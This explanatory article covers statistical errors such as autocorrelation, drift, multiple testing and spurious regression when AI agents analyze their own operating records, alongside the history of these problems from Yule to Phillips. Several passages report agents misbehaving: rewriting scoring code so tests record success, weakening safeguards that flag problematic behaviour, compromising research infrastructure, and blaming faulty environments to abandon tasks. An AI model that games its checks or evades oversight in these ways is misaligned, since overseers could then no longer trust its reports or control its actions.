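# Statistical errors when AI agents analyze their own operating records

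## What an agent's operating record contains and what a significance test assumes

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result, and picks the next action, until it finishes or hits a limit. Each full run is called a session. An agent that works for weeks runs hundreds or thousands of sessions, and each one leaves an entry with its time, cost, delays and errors, usually followed by a grade. Engineers call this dated record telemetry.

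An agent's telemetry can suggest ways to improve the agent. For example, a rise in grades after a change of model suggests keeping the new model, and a cluster of errors at night suggests moving the work to the morning. Some agents now search their own records for such patterns, as an autonomous agent called Bob did between March and May 2026. The usual tool for telling a real pattern from chance is the significance test, but telemetry tends to violate the test's assumptions. Economists and statisticians had the same problem with data on prices and harvests in the 1920s.

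### What the record holds

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and co-authors elsewhere, uses the word "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use. This includes the instructions to the model, its replies and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as time stamps, error codes and counts of tokens (chunks of text, each roughly a short word). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the same material into inputs, execution and outputs. They count grading among the outputs and want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision, because grading can itself be a source of variation.

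Statistical analysis uses only a small part of this text, arranged as a table with one row per session. The four rows here are made up, but the columns are typical.

| Start | Model | Tokens | Reply delay | Errors | Grade | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A | 41,000 | 3.1 s | 0 | 0.80 | version 1 |
| 09:35 | A | 46,000 | 9.4 s | 2 | 0.60 | version 1 |
| 10:10 | A | 44,000 | 8.8 s | 3 | 0.55 | version 1 |
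| 10:45 | B | 29,000 | 3.0 s | 0 | 0.85 | version 2 |

Even a row can be hard to define. Anthropic can follow sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, from start to finish. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to join separate requests from customers' agents into sessions, so it analyzed single tool calls for those agents instead. As a result, an agent that makes many small calls counts more in the results than one that does the same job in a few.

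The grade is the column people care about most and the hardest to get right. A formula may assign it by checking whether the answer matches a stored string or the agent's code passes a set of tests. Alternatively, a second language model may read the session and score it against written criteria. Dubois and colleagues show the advantage of the second method. To count sessions in which an agent had refused to do a cybersecurity task, they first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed clear refusals because models word them in many different ways. A language model given four defined categories did far better, choosing the same label as the human researcher in 99.0% of cases.

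Few graders are checked that carefully, and scoring formulas fail too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of automatically graded programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected include a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was.

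### Who analyzes it, and for what

An agent may read its own record to choose its prompts, its working hours or the model it runs on. A research agent, which chooses and runs analyses or experiments itself, may read another system's record to decide which experiment to run next. Overseers, who may be people, institutions or separate monitoring systems, read records to decide whether to give an agent more freedom or whether a model is fit for release.

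Developers already have agents do part of this reading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. One of the agents' jobs was to watch training runs for problems. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and it leaves a time series of errors and losses much like an agent's own. OpenAI estimated that the agents succeeded at this job without human intervention 79% of the time between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For writing the code that serves models to users, the figure was 25%.

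*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the company's staff as still making the larger decisions, setting priorities and choosing whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But they increasingly work from numbers that agents produced or graded.

Some uses of a record don't need statistics. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a search for dangerous acts may need only a handful of confirmed incidents. If a coding agent deleted a database, nobody has to test whether the deletion was statistically significant. Claims about rates, trends and causes do need tests, and an agent makes such claims when it tries to improve itself.

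### The vocabulary of a significance test

Suppose an agent gets a grade between 0 and 1 for each session. Its last 100 sessions on an old model have a mean grade of 0.70, and its first 100 on a new model have a mean of 0.76. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, is 0.20 in both groups.

The standard error measures how far a mean of 100 sessions would typically differ from its long-run value by chance. The textbook formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations, which gives 0.20/√100 = 0.02 for each mean. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028.

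The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect: here, that both models would earn the same grade in the long run. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data. The observed gap of 0.06 is 2.1 standard errors wide, and this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.034. Many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the agent would report that the new model raised its grades. (It does not follow that there is a 97% chance that the new model is better. The p-value takes the null hypothesis as true and asks about the data, not the other way round.)

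Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no such relation. Sessions that use more tokens usually take longer, so tokens and duration have a positive correlation.

The remaining terms concern time series, which are measurements of one quantity in order of time. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself a fixed number of steps earlier, and that number of steps is the lag. In the table above, the reply delay is high at 09:35 and still high at 10:10, as one would expect if the provider's servers were slow during that period. A long record with many such spells has positive autocorrelation at lag 1. Smoothing the data for a chart can also add autocorrelation. Anthropic plotted the length of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work as a seven-day rolling average, a common and sensible way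 to smooth a noisy curve. Neighbouring points on such a curve share six of their seven days, so they would have a correlation of 6/7, or 0.86, even if the daily values were independent.

A series is stationary if its mean, variance (the square of the standard deviation) and autocorrelations stay the same over time. An agent's error rate is close to stationary if it stays around 4% all month and varies by about the same amount each week, but not if it falls from 8% to 2% as engineers repair the agent's tools.

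In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. An agent's backlog of waiting tasks can behave this way, because each hour's backlog is the previous hour's plus new arrivals minus finished work. If the hourly change averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 tasks, and the queue never empties, the backlog after 100 hours will typically be about 50 tasks (5 × √100) from where it started. The backlog has no tendency to return to its starting level, so a chart of it will appear to show a trend even though each hourly change was random.

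### Three assumptions, and how telemetry breaks them

The p-value of 0.034 is correct only under certain conditions.

A significance test assumes **independent observations**, which here means that one session's grade doesn't help predict the next one's. But an agent's sessions share servers, stored notes, a code base and often a user, so bad sessions tend to occur close together.

The effect can be large. Suppose the grades in the example have an autocorrelation of 0.6 at lag 1, fading steadily at longer lags. Then the mean of each group of 100 sessions is only about as precise as the mean of 25 independent sessions. This equivalent number of independent sessions is called the effective sample size. The standard errors double, so the gap of 0.06 is now only about one standard error. The p-value rises from 0.034 to roughly 0.29, which means the agent has learned very little about its new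 model.

Shared users have a similar effect. A later analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so many sessions must have come from repeat users. How much this matters depends on the question. A random sample of sessions can describe the traffic of one period well. But an agent that uses its latest 200 sessions to predict the next month does not have a random sample.

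A significance test assumes that the process producing the grades stays the same, apart from the change being tested. But an agent's tasks, tools and users change from week to week, often at the same time as its model.

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and around the same time its longest stretches of work became shorter. Anthropic suggested that the new users might have changed the mix of sessions, or that people had returned from the holidays with more narrowly defined tasks, but it could not separate the two explanations. OpenAI's records contain a more abrupt change on 20 July 2026, when the company shut down the service that hosted its training environments after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions. A comparison of records from before and after that date will include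 the effects of the shutdown as well as whatever the analyst meant to study.

Slow drift is harder to spot than a shutdown. OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to EconoTimes, the company warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise could reflect better agents, a different choice of tasks, or both.

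A significance test assumes that the analyst chose a single hypothesis before looking at the data. An agent breaks this assumption if it scans all the columns in its record and then tests whichever pair looks most promising.

A record with twelve columns contains 66 pairs of columns, and an agent can test them all in seconds. If all twelve columns were pure noise, about three pairs would still pass the 0.05 threshold on average.

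An analysis that ignores any of this is likely to produce an inflated finding, which is a reported effect that is larger or more certain than the data support. An inflated finding isn't necessarily false. The new model in the example may well be better, but the agent can't honestly report a p-value of 0.034 for that claim.

Published advice on log analysis offers little help with dependent observations. The guide by Dubois and colleagues does not mention them. Much of the advice in the last of its seven steps, on using results, is sound, such as comparing against a baseline, plotting the data, and reporting on whole populations of sessions rather than striking examples. The step also calls for "rigorous statistics" and gives hierarchical Bayesian models as an example. These are regressions that estimate an effect for each group, such as each task or model, using data from the other groups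 to inform each estimate. Such a model can account for similarity between sessions that share a task if the analyst includes task in the model, but it accounts for similarity between sessions run in the same hour only if the analyst also adds a term for time.

The guide is written mostly for evaluations. Its worked example uses ten independent runs of each of 40 security challenges, so order in time matters much less than it does for an agent that carries its notes from one day to the next. But the guide also suggests asking questions about a whole database of logs, including "What population-level shifts occurred after a certain time?", and drift and autocorrelation do the most harm when answering that kind of question. It also recommends that researchers explore the logs and then sharpen the question, which is a good way to find hypotheses, but testing them on the same logs breaks the rule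 about choosing in advance.

### When the measuring changes, or the agent writes the entry

Better statistics would not fix every problem, because the numbers in the record may not measure the same thing throughout. In the last row of the table above, the agent switched to model B and the grader to version 2 in the same session. The grade went up, and no test on that column can identify which change was responsible.

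There are good reasons to change a grader or its definitions. Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent and capable model as a grader, then validating the whole setup again, because models respond differently to the same instructions. Partway through their own example, they also decided to count it as an indirect refusal when an agent abandoned a task while claiming that it was unsolvable or that its computing environment was faulty. They then reran the grader on their logs. In a live record, where old grades often stay as they are, the number of recorded refusals would have jumped on the day the definition changed, even with no change in the agent's behaviour.

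Exclusion rules can also shift a series. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks produce 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear results, the success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the next month's classifier labels ten of those failures unclear, the rate rises to 40 out of 70, or 57%, even though the agents completed no additional tasks. Coverage also changes. OpenAI's usage figures include most but not all agent activity, because the tools researchers use keep changing.

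The other complication is that the agent writes part of its own record, which has no real counterpart in rainfall or grain prices. Its reasoning, its summaries and its account of why a session failed all go into the log, and a model grader reads them. The agents that blamed a faulty environment were in effect recording the cause of failure themselves. Dubois and colleagues also note that model graders sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, and can prefer longer answers, so an agent may raise its grades by becoming wordier.

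Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which agents rewrote the scoring code so that it recorded success regardless of their performance. EconoTimes covered an OpenAI incident report of 20 October 2026 in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. After a change like that, an overseer who counts flags per week would see fewer of them, and the drop could be statistically significant.

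## Correlations between unrelated series and the effective sample size, 1926 to 1946

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the British statistician George Udny Yule examined why two quantities with no plausible connection can correlate so strongly that the ordinary significance test rules out chance. He traced the problem to observations that resemble their neighbours, which is also the most common fault in an agent's telemetry.

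### Marriages and deaths

Yule correlated the Church of England's share of marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was +0.95. If the 46 pairs had been independent draws from two unrelated quantities, the correlation's standard error would have been 1/√46, or about 0.147. The observed value was more than six standard errors from zero, and Yule put the odds against such a result arising by chance at many millions to one.

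He thought the correlation had no meaning at all, though he joked that an enthusiast could attribute both declines to the progress of science.

Some statisticians attributed the correlation to "the common influence of the time-factor" on both series. Yule found this unsatisfying because time doesn't cause anything by itself. The phrase only implies some unnamed third quantity, now called a confounder, that changes over the years and moves both series. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a long enough record of marriages and deaths. If so, the formula that gave odds of many millions to one had to be "very badly wrong". Even if the standard error were doubled, the correlation would still look significant.

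An analyst who suspects a confounder can look for it in another column of the agent's record and adjust for it. If the correlation is due to chance, no column will explain it, and the analyst needs a longer record or a standard error based on the effective sample size.

Yule then checked the formula's assumptions. One is that the observations are independent, and the yearly death rates plainly were not. Only one value in the first 23 years was below the average for the whole period, and only five in the last 23 years were above it.

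### Yule's artificial series

To see how misleading a correlation could be, Yule considered two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. Within a short window, however, each wave is nearly straight, so their correlation is close to +1 or −1. Among randomly chosen windows, the correlations furthest from zero are the most common. Lengthening the window makes these extremes smaller, but they remain the most common values until the window covers the whole cycle.

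Real series are not sine waves, so he also made artificial series with playing cards. He took two packs without the court cards, counted black cards as positive, red cards as negative and tens as zero, and shuffled thoroughly after each draw. The draws formed a series of independent values, and their running total formed a random walk. For a smoother series, he summed the draws over a moving window of eleven and took the running total of those sums, so that a rise at one step tended to follow a rise at the step before.

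Yule cut his series into samples of ten values and calculated 600 correlations between unrelated series for each kind of series. He later repeated the random-walk experiment with fresh draws for each correlation, using numbered cardboard wads from shotgun cartridges. The shares below are calculated from his counts.

| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.7 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
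| Independent draws | 2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 21% | 3% |
| Walks with correlated steps | 70% | 37% |

Yule tentatively concluded that nonsense correlations come from series like those in the bottom row, where both the values and the changes between them persist. Such a series has no lasting correlation with the date, because it wanders up and down without limit. But over any short stretch it tends to keep moving in one direction, and so does any other series of the same kind. Yule accepted that time could be responsible for nonsense correlations only in this sense.

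His answer did not fit his opening example very well, and he wrote in a footnote that the death rate looked more like a slow drift with oscillations on top. Economic data supported his answer better. Orcutt and James (1948), in *Testing the Significance of Correlation Between Time Series*, started from an earlier finding that 52 economic series could all have come from a walk in which 30% of each step carries over into the next.

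Yule underestimated the problem with plain random walks, though. He thought their correlations scattered more than the usual formula allowed but did not "tend definitely to mislead". That is just about defensible for series of ten observations, where the usual 5% threshold is 0.63 and between a fifth and a third of his random-walk correlations exceeded it. In longer series, a much larger share exceeds the 5% threshold.

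### Why a longer record does not help a random walk

Yule left the general mathematics "to more competent hands". The central result came 91 years later, when Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, calculated the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks in the limit of very many steps. The variance is 0.240522, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. In their simulations of 10,000-step walks, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to +0.83. For 10,000 independent pairs of observations, the ordinary formula gives a range of about ±0.02.

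More data doesn't help because long and short random walks have similar shapes. If a chart of 10,000 steps is shrunk to the size of a chart of 100 steps, both show a few long swings with smaller wiggles on top. The correlation coefficient ignores the scale of both axes, so it depends mostly on whether the few long swings in one series happen to line up with those in the other. Extra readings only add detail to the same few swings.

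Ernst and colleagues note that the problem disappears if one correlates the steps instead of the running totals. An agent relating its task backlog to the size of its notes file, for example, could therefore correlate the hourly changes in each. Economists found in the 1970s that regressions between random walks have the same problem.

Switching to rank correlations does not solve the problem. They use only the order of the values, and analysts often choose them because they are less sensitive to outliers. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations also stay scattered, with standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.33. With 2,000 observations, a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.044 is significant at the 5% level under the standard test. In simulations of that length, each coefficient's test gave a significant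 result for about 94% of independent pairs.

Xie and Zhu also worked out a corrected threshold, about 0.81 for Spearman's coefficient, which brings the false positive rate back to roughly 5%. However, the corrected test can miss real relations. They built a pair of walks in which each step of one is an exact function of the matching step of the other, and in long records the test flags that pair no more often than an unrelated one.

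Distance correlation can detect curved relations as well as straight ones, and for independent observations its true value is zero only when the two quantities are unrelated. In a companion paper, *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) found that it averaged 0.50 between independent random walks of 5,000 steps, compared with 0.025 between the steps themselves.

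An agent with plenty of computing time might well try a permutation test, which shuffles one series many times and counts how often the shuffled data show as strong an association as the real data. With random walks, they almost never do, whether or not the two series are related, because shuffling destroys the long swings that produced the association. For unrelated random walks, the probability of a false positive therefore approaches 100% as the record grows.

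### The effective sample size of a mean

Many columns in an agent's record, such as reply delays and error rates, wander but usually return to a normal level, unlike a random walk. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) recounts that the correlation between two independent series of the simplest such kind settles around zero as the record gets longer. It settles more slowly than it would if the observations within each series were independent, and the effective sample size measures how much more slowly.

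The mean of a single series is the easiest place to start. Take n readings from a stationary series with variance σ² and autocorrelation ρₖ at lag k. The variance of their sum is the total of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs of readings. In n of those pairs a reading is matched with itself, and each contributes σ². For every lag k there are 2(n − k) pairs that lie k steps apart, and each contributes σ²ρₖ. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the mean:

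Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], summing over k from 1 to n − 1

When the readings are independent, every ρₖ is zero, the bracket equals 1, and the formula reduces to the textbook σ²/n. Otherwise, the bracket is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size.

The sum becomes simple if each value depends only on the last one. In such a series, which statisticians call first-order autoregressive or AR(1), each reading's distance from the long-run mean is ρ times the previous reading's distance, plus an independent shock. A shock of size 1 has shrunk to ρ after one step, ρ² after two and ρ³ after three, and the autocorrelations fade in the same way, so ρₖ = ρᵏ. In a long record the autocorrelations have died out well before k/n becomes noticeable, so one can drop the factor (1 − k/n). The series ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … adds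 up to ρ/(1 − ρ), and the bracket becomes

1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The effective sample size for the mean is therefore

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For the earlier example of 100 graded sessions with an autocorrelation of 0.6, this gives 100 × 0.4/1.6 = 25.

The estimate of σ² needs a smaller correction. Readings that resemble each other lie closer to their own average than to the long-run mean, so the usual sample variance is too low. The shortfall, as a fraction of σ², is roughly 1 divided by the effective sample size. It is about 3% with 38 effective observations, which hardly matters, but 25% with four. Zięba's *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* reports that Bayley and Hammersley published an unbiased estimator in 1946.

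### Bartlett's formula for a correlation

The British statistician Maurice Bartlett studied correlations between two series in 1935. Suppose that series x and y are independent and are both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation r is then roughly the average of the n products xₜyₜ, so the formula for the mean can be used to find how precise r is.

The products have mean 0 and variance 1. Because x and y are independent, the autocorrelation of the products at lag k is the autocorrelation of x at that lag times the autocorrelation of y. If both series are AR(1), this is (ρxρy)ᵏ. The products therefore have the same pattern of autocorrelation as before, with ρxρy in place of ρ, and the effective sample size for the correlation is

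n(1 − ρxρy)/(1 + ρxρy)

Anděl and Antoch's *On Bartlett's Test for Correlation Between Time Series* (1998) describes the usual procedure, which is to treat r as an ordinary correlation from this smaller number of observations.

Suppose an agent logs its reply delay and error rate every hour for 30 days. Each series has 720 readings and an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one hour to the next. The effective sample size for estimating the mean delay is 720 × 0.1/1.9, or about 38. For the correlation between delay and error rate, the product of the two autocorrelations, ρxρy, is 0.81, so the effective sample size is 720 × 0.19/1.81, or about 76.

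Now suppose the agent finds a correlation of 0.2 between delay and errors. The usual test statistic is

t = r √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

With n = 720, t is 5.5 and the p-value is below one in ten million. With n = 76, t is about 1.75 and the p-value is about 0.08. Using the larger n, the agent would have reported a near-certain link between slow replies and errors, although the correlation is not significant even at the customary 5% level. Climate researchers often make the same substitution. *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses it to test correlations between weather series.

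The formula depends only on the product of the two autocorrelations. If the error rate had no autocorrelation, ρxρy would be zero and the effective sample size for the correlation would be the full 720 observations, even though it would still be 38 for the mean delay. An agent that corrects every test by the same factor will therefore be too strict with some pairs of columns and too lenient with others.

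The formula also helps explain Yule's correlation between marriages and deaths. He did not report their autocorrelations, but if both had been 0.95, the 46 years of data would have been equivalent to 2.4 independent observations. Almost any two smooth curves can match on so few observations. As both autocorrelations approach 1, the effective sample size falls to zero, which is consistent with the failure of ordinary tests on random walks of any length.

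Bartlett's formula is for testing whether a correlation is zero. It is inaccurate when the two series really are related, as *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity* points out in the context of brain imaging. The agent in the example can use the effective sample size of 76 to judge whether the correlation of 0.2 might be due to chance, but should not use it to put a margin of error around 0.2.

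### Short records

Both short formulas are approximations for long records. When the record is short and the autocorrelation is strong, Bartlett's version is too strict. Anděl and Antoch cite simulations of two series with 30 observations each and autocorrelations of 0.9. Under Bartlett's approximation, a correlation had to reach 0.87 to be significant at the 5% level, but the correct threshold in the simulations was 0.71. In Anděl and Antoch's own simulations, with autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.9, the gap was still large at 50 observations (0.62 against 0.49 for a one-sided test) but small at 500 (0.184 against 0.180).

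Those comparisons take the true autocorrelations as known. An agent has to estimate them from the same record, and in a short record the estimates tend to be too low because the long-run mean is unknown and deviations are measured from the sample's own average. Those deviations must add up to zero, so a high value pushes the others down slightly. For independent data, Yule gave the correlation between any two deviations in a sample of n as −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 in a sample of ten. The bias is larger for a slowly moving series, because a short sample may lie entirely above or below the long-run mean, and subtracting the sample's average removes that difference.

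For an AR(1) series, a standard approximation for the bias in the estimated autocorrelation is −(1 + 3ρ)/n. With 48 hourly readings (two days of telemetry) and a true autocorrelation of 0.9, the estimate will be about 0.82 on average. If both series have this bias, Bartlett's formula will give 9 effective observations instead of the 5 it would give with the true values. In the 30-day record, the bias is only about 0.005 and makes little difference.

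Estimated autocorrelations are subject to chance error as well as bias. In 1946 Bartlett published formulas for their variances and covariances. Quenouille (1947) noted in *A Large-Sample Test for the Goodness of Fit of Autoregressive Schemes* that these formulas hold whatever the distribution of the random shocks. For the lag-1 autocorrelation of an AR(1) series, the standard error is √((1 − ρ²)/n). In the two-day record that is about 0.06, so an estimate of 0.76 or 0.88 would not be unusual.

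Autocorrelation estimates can vary even more at longer lags. Yule used playing cards to generate three random walks of 100 terms by the same method, and their autocorrelations at lag 10 were 0.78, 0.52 and 0.24. Estimates at longer lags can also be too high. *On autoregressive time series* describes artificial series whose autocorrelations could fade considerably more slowly in a short record than theory predicts.

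The strictness of Bartlett's threshold and the low estimate of ρ have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. With two days of data, it makes sense to collect more.

### Slow decay and daily cycles

The short formulas use only the lag-1 autocorrelation and assume that the rest follow from it. This assumption fails badly for one series in Yule's paper, an index of wheat prices in Western Europe from 1545 to 1844. The index's autocorrelation was 0.92 at a lag of one year and still 0.53 at a lag of 40 years. In an AR(1) series with the same lag-1 autocorrelation, it would be only 0.04 at 40 years.

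The short formula gives about 12 effective observations for the mean of those 300 prices. The full formula, using Yule's first 40 autocorrelations, gives about 6, and that ignores every lag beyond 40. Part of the persistence comes from the index's long-run rise, from around 20 or 30 in the early years to 100, 200 and more later. An agent's record may likewise combine a slow trend with bad spells that last for days.

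In some series the autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum keeps growing as the record gets longer. *Statistical Methodology for Nonperiodic Cycles* (Mandelbrot, 1972) proposed a family of processes called fractional noises for studying economic fluctuations, and the persistent ones behave this way. For a strongly persistent fractional noise, ten times as much data may cut the standard error of the mean by only a fifth, compared with two-thirds for independent data. Such a series therefore has no fixed ratio of effective observations to readings.

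Daily cycles break the formulas in another way, because autocorrelation dies away at long lags only if the series is not periodic (Hartmann, 2016, *ATM 552 Notes*). An agent's hourly delays may follow the working day of the people who share its servers. Readings 24 hours apart are then alike and readings 12 hours apart are opposites, throughout the record.

A daily cycle does little harm to the mean of one series, because the highs and lows cancel over whole days, but it can badly distort a correlation between two series. Suppose that a smooth daily cycle accounts for half the variance in delay and half the variance in errors, and that everything else is independent noise. The correlation will then depend on when the two cycles peak. It will be close to +0.5 if they peak at the same hour, 0 if they peak six hours apart and −0.5 if they peak twelve hours apart.

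If the timing is random, the typical size of the correlation is about 0.35, as it would be with 8 independent observations. A year of readings is no more informative here than a month of readings, because the timing is set by chance only once in either case. Yet Bartlett's short formula, which uses only the lag-1 autocorrelations, would give about 450 effective observations for the month.

The timing often has a cause. For example, people may send an agent harder tasks in the afternoon, when the servers are also slow. Delay and errors will then be correlated every month, even if delay causes no errors. A simple first step is to subtract the average for that hour of the day from each reading and correlate what remains. Analysts can also treat each day as one unit, a method that economists developed much later.

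For slow decay, the analyst can replace Bartlett's short formula with the full sum, using the estimated autocorrelations of both series at every lag:

effective sample size = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρx,ₖ ρy,ₖ]

Correlation estimates at long lags come from few pairs of readings and are mostly noise, so the analyst has to cut off the sum at some lag or shrink the later terms, as *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* advises. The result can depend on the cutoff.

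The estimated variance of r can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. In that case the parametric test in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* follows a common recommendation and sets the variance to 1/n, the value for independent data. A person running one test might notice this, but an agent running thousands would need to log each occurrence, because otherwise it will treat readings as independent when the correction has failed.

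## Regressions between drifting series, 1974 to 1987

By the early 1970s, economists were forecasting with large systems of equations, and the results were disappointing. Castle and Hendry, in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, recount that simple models using only a series' own past often forecast better. The equations came from regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line,

y = α + βx + error

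by choosing the α and β that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The slope β is the estimated change in y for each extra unit of x. The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and a t beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level.

In a regression with a single x, the significance test for the slope is the same as the one for a correlation, so it fails in the same way on the drifting series that Yule studied. A regression is spurious if it shows a strong, significant relation between unrelated series because both drift.

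### Granger and Newbold's simulation

Clive Granger and Paul Newbold, at the University of Nottingham, suspected that economics journals were full of regressions between drifting series. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), they generated two independent random walks of 50 steps, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. About three-quarters of the slopes were significant at the 5% level. The average size of t was 4.5, when a valid test would have given about 0.8. They concluded that the standard error was too small by a factor of 5.6, so t would have to reach about 11.2, rather than 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

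They then looked for warning signs, using two standard summaries of a regression. One is R², the share of the variance in y that the fitted line accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1, and with a single x it is the square of the correlation. The other is the Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures whether neighbouring residuals resemble each other. A residual eₜ is the gap between the actual y and the fitted line at time t, and the statistic is

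d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ² ≈ 2(1 − r₁)

where r₁ is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals. Independent residuals give a value near 2. If each residual is close to the one before it, the differences in the numerator are small and d is near 0.

The ordinary standard error assumes independent errors. But if y is a random walk unrelated to x, the fitted line can't remove the drift in y, so the residuals drift too. Granger and Newbold's larger experiment shows this, again with 100 runs of 50 steps for each row. The R² values are averages, corrected for the number of explanatory series.

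| Data | Unrelated explanatory series | Significant at 5% | R² | Durbin-Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Random walks | 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Changes in the walks | 1 | 8% | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| Changes in the walks | 5 | 6% | 0.012 | 1.99 |

Adding more unrelated series made spurious results more common. An agent that regresses its grades on five unrelated, drifting columns is almost certain to get a significant result and may well get a high R².

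Granger and Newbold found the same symptoms in published work. One economist had regressed British consumption on the money stock and a measure of spending for 1947 to 1962, with an R² of 0.99 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.59. The near-perfect fit came entirely from the drift, since regressing the yearly changes of the same series gave an R² of −0.03 (adjusted R² can be negative) and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 2.21.

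Econometricians drew a rule of thumb from this, which Castle and Hendry give as treating a regression as suspect when R² is greater than the Durbin-Watson statistic. The rule is useful but misses many spurious regressions. In the first row of the table, the average R² is below the average Durbin-Watson statistic, yet 76% of the regressions were falsely significant. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also notes that a regression can be spurious without showing this pattern. Granger and Newbold's own advice was stricter, that strongly autocorrelated residuals mean the equation is wrong, however high R² is.

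### Why a longer record strengthens the false finding

Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, supplied the theory. He proved that in a regression between independent random walks the t-statistic doesn't settle down as the record grows. It diverges. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), in *Spurious Regression*, summarizes the results for n observations:

- t = Oₚ(√n), which means that t typically grows in proportion to the square root of n
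- β̂ = Oₚ(1) and R² = Oₚ(1), which here means that the estimated slope and R² stay random and do not shrink to zero
- the Durbin-Watson statistic tends to 0

The first result follows from the t statistic for a correlation r, which grows with √n unless r shrinks to compensate. The correlation between independent random walks does not shrink as n grows. A correlation of 0.5 gives a t of 4 with 50 observations, 8 with 200 and 41 with 5,000.

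Almost any correlation between two drifting series will pass a significance test if the record is long enough. Castle and Hendry put the rate of false positives at around 70% for random walks of 100 steps at the 5% level. At 1,000 steps it is 90%, even at the stricter 1% level. If an agent responds to a doubtful finding by waiting for more sessions, the p-value will fall and the agent will become more confident, even though the series are unrelated.

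The last of Phillips's results is more helpful. The Durbin-Watson statistic falls towards zero as the record gets longer, so its warning also becomes clearer to anyone who checks it.

Spurious results also occur between series that eventually return to their average. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found them between stationary autocorrelated series at every sample size they tried. By Bartlett's formula, if both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, roughly half of all unrelated pairs in a long record appear significant. Unlike the rate for random walks, this rate stays near one half as the record grows.

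Phillips later defended such regressions in one respect, arguing in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that a regression of one drifting series on another, independent one can be valid. Over a given period, a random walk traces a particular curve, which other curves, including other random walks, can describe, much as a polynomial in time could. This is true, but such a regression only describes the series. An agent could use the size of its memory to summarize how its grades moved last spring, but not to infer that a larger memory would raise them.

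### Rainfall and British prices

David Hendry, an econometrician then at the London School of Economics, produced the best-known spurious regression on purpose. In 1980 he showed that cumulative rainfall in the United Kingdom explained price inflation better than the money stock did. The comparison was awkward because many economists regarded the money supply as the main cause of inflation.

The regression fits well mostly because the rainfall is cumulative. Rainfall in a given quarter has no lasting trend, but a running total of it can only go up. The price level is also a running total of all past inflation. Two totals that rise over the same decades will fit each other closely, whatever they measure. Ventosa-Santaulària describes a similar regression by Plosser and Schwert, in which accumulated sunspots accounted for 82% of the variance in nominal income (both in logarithms).

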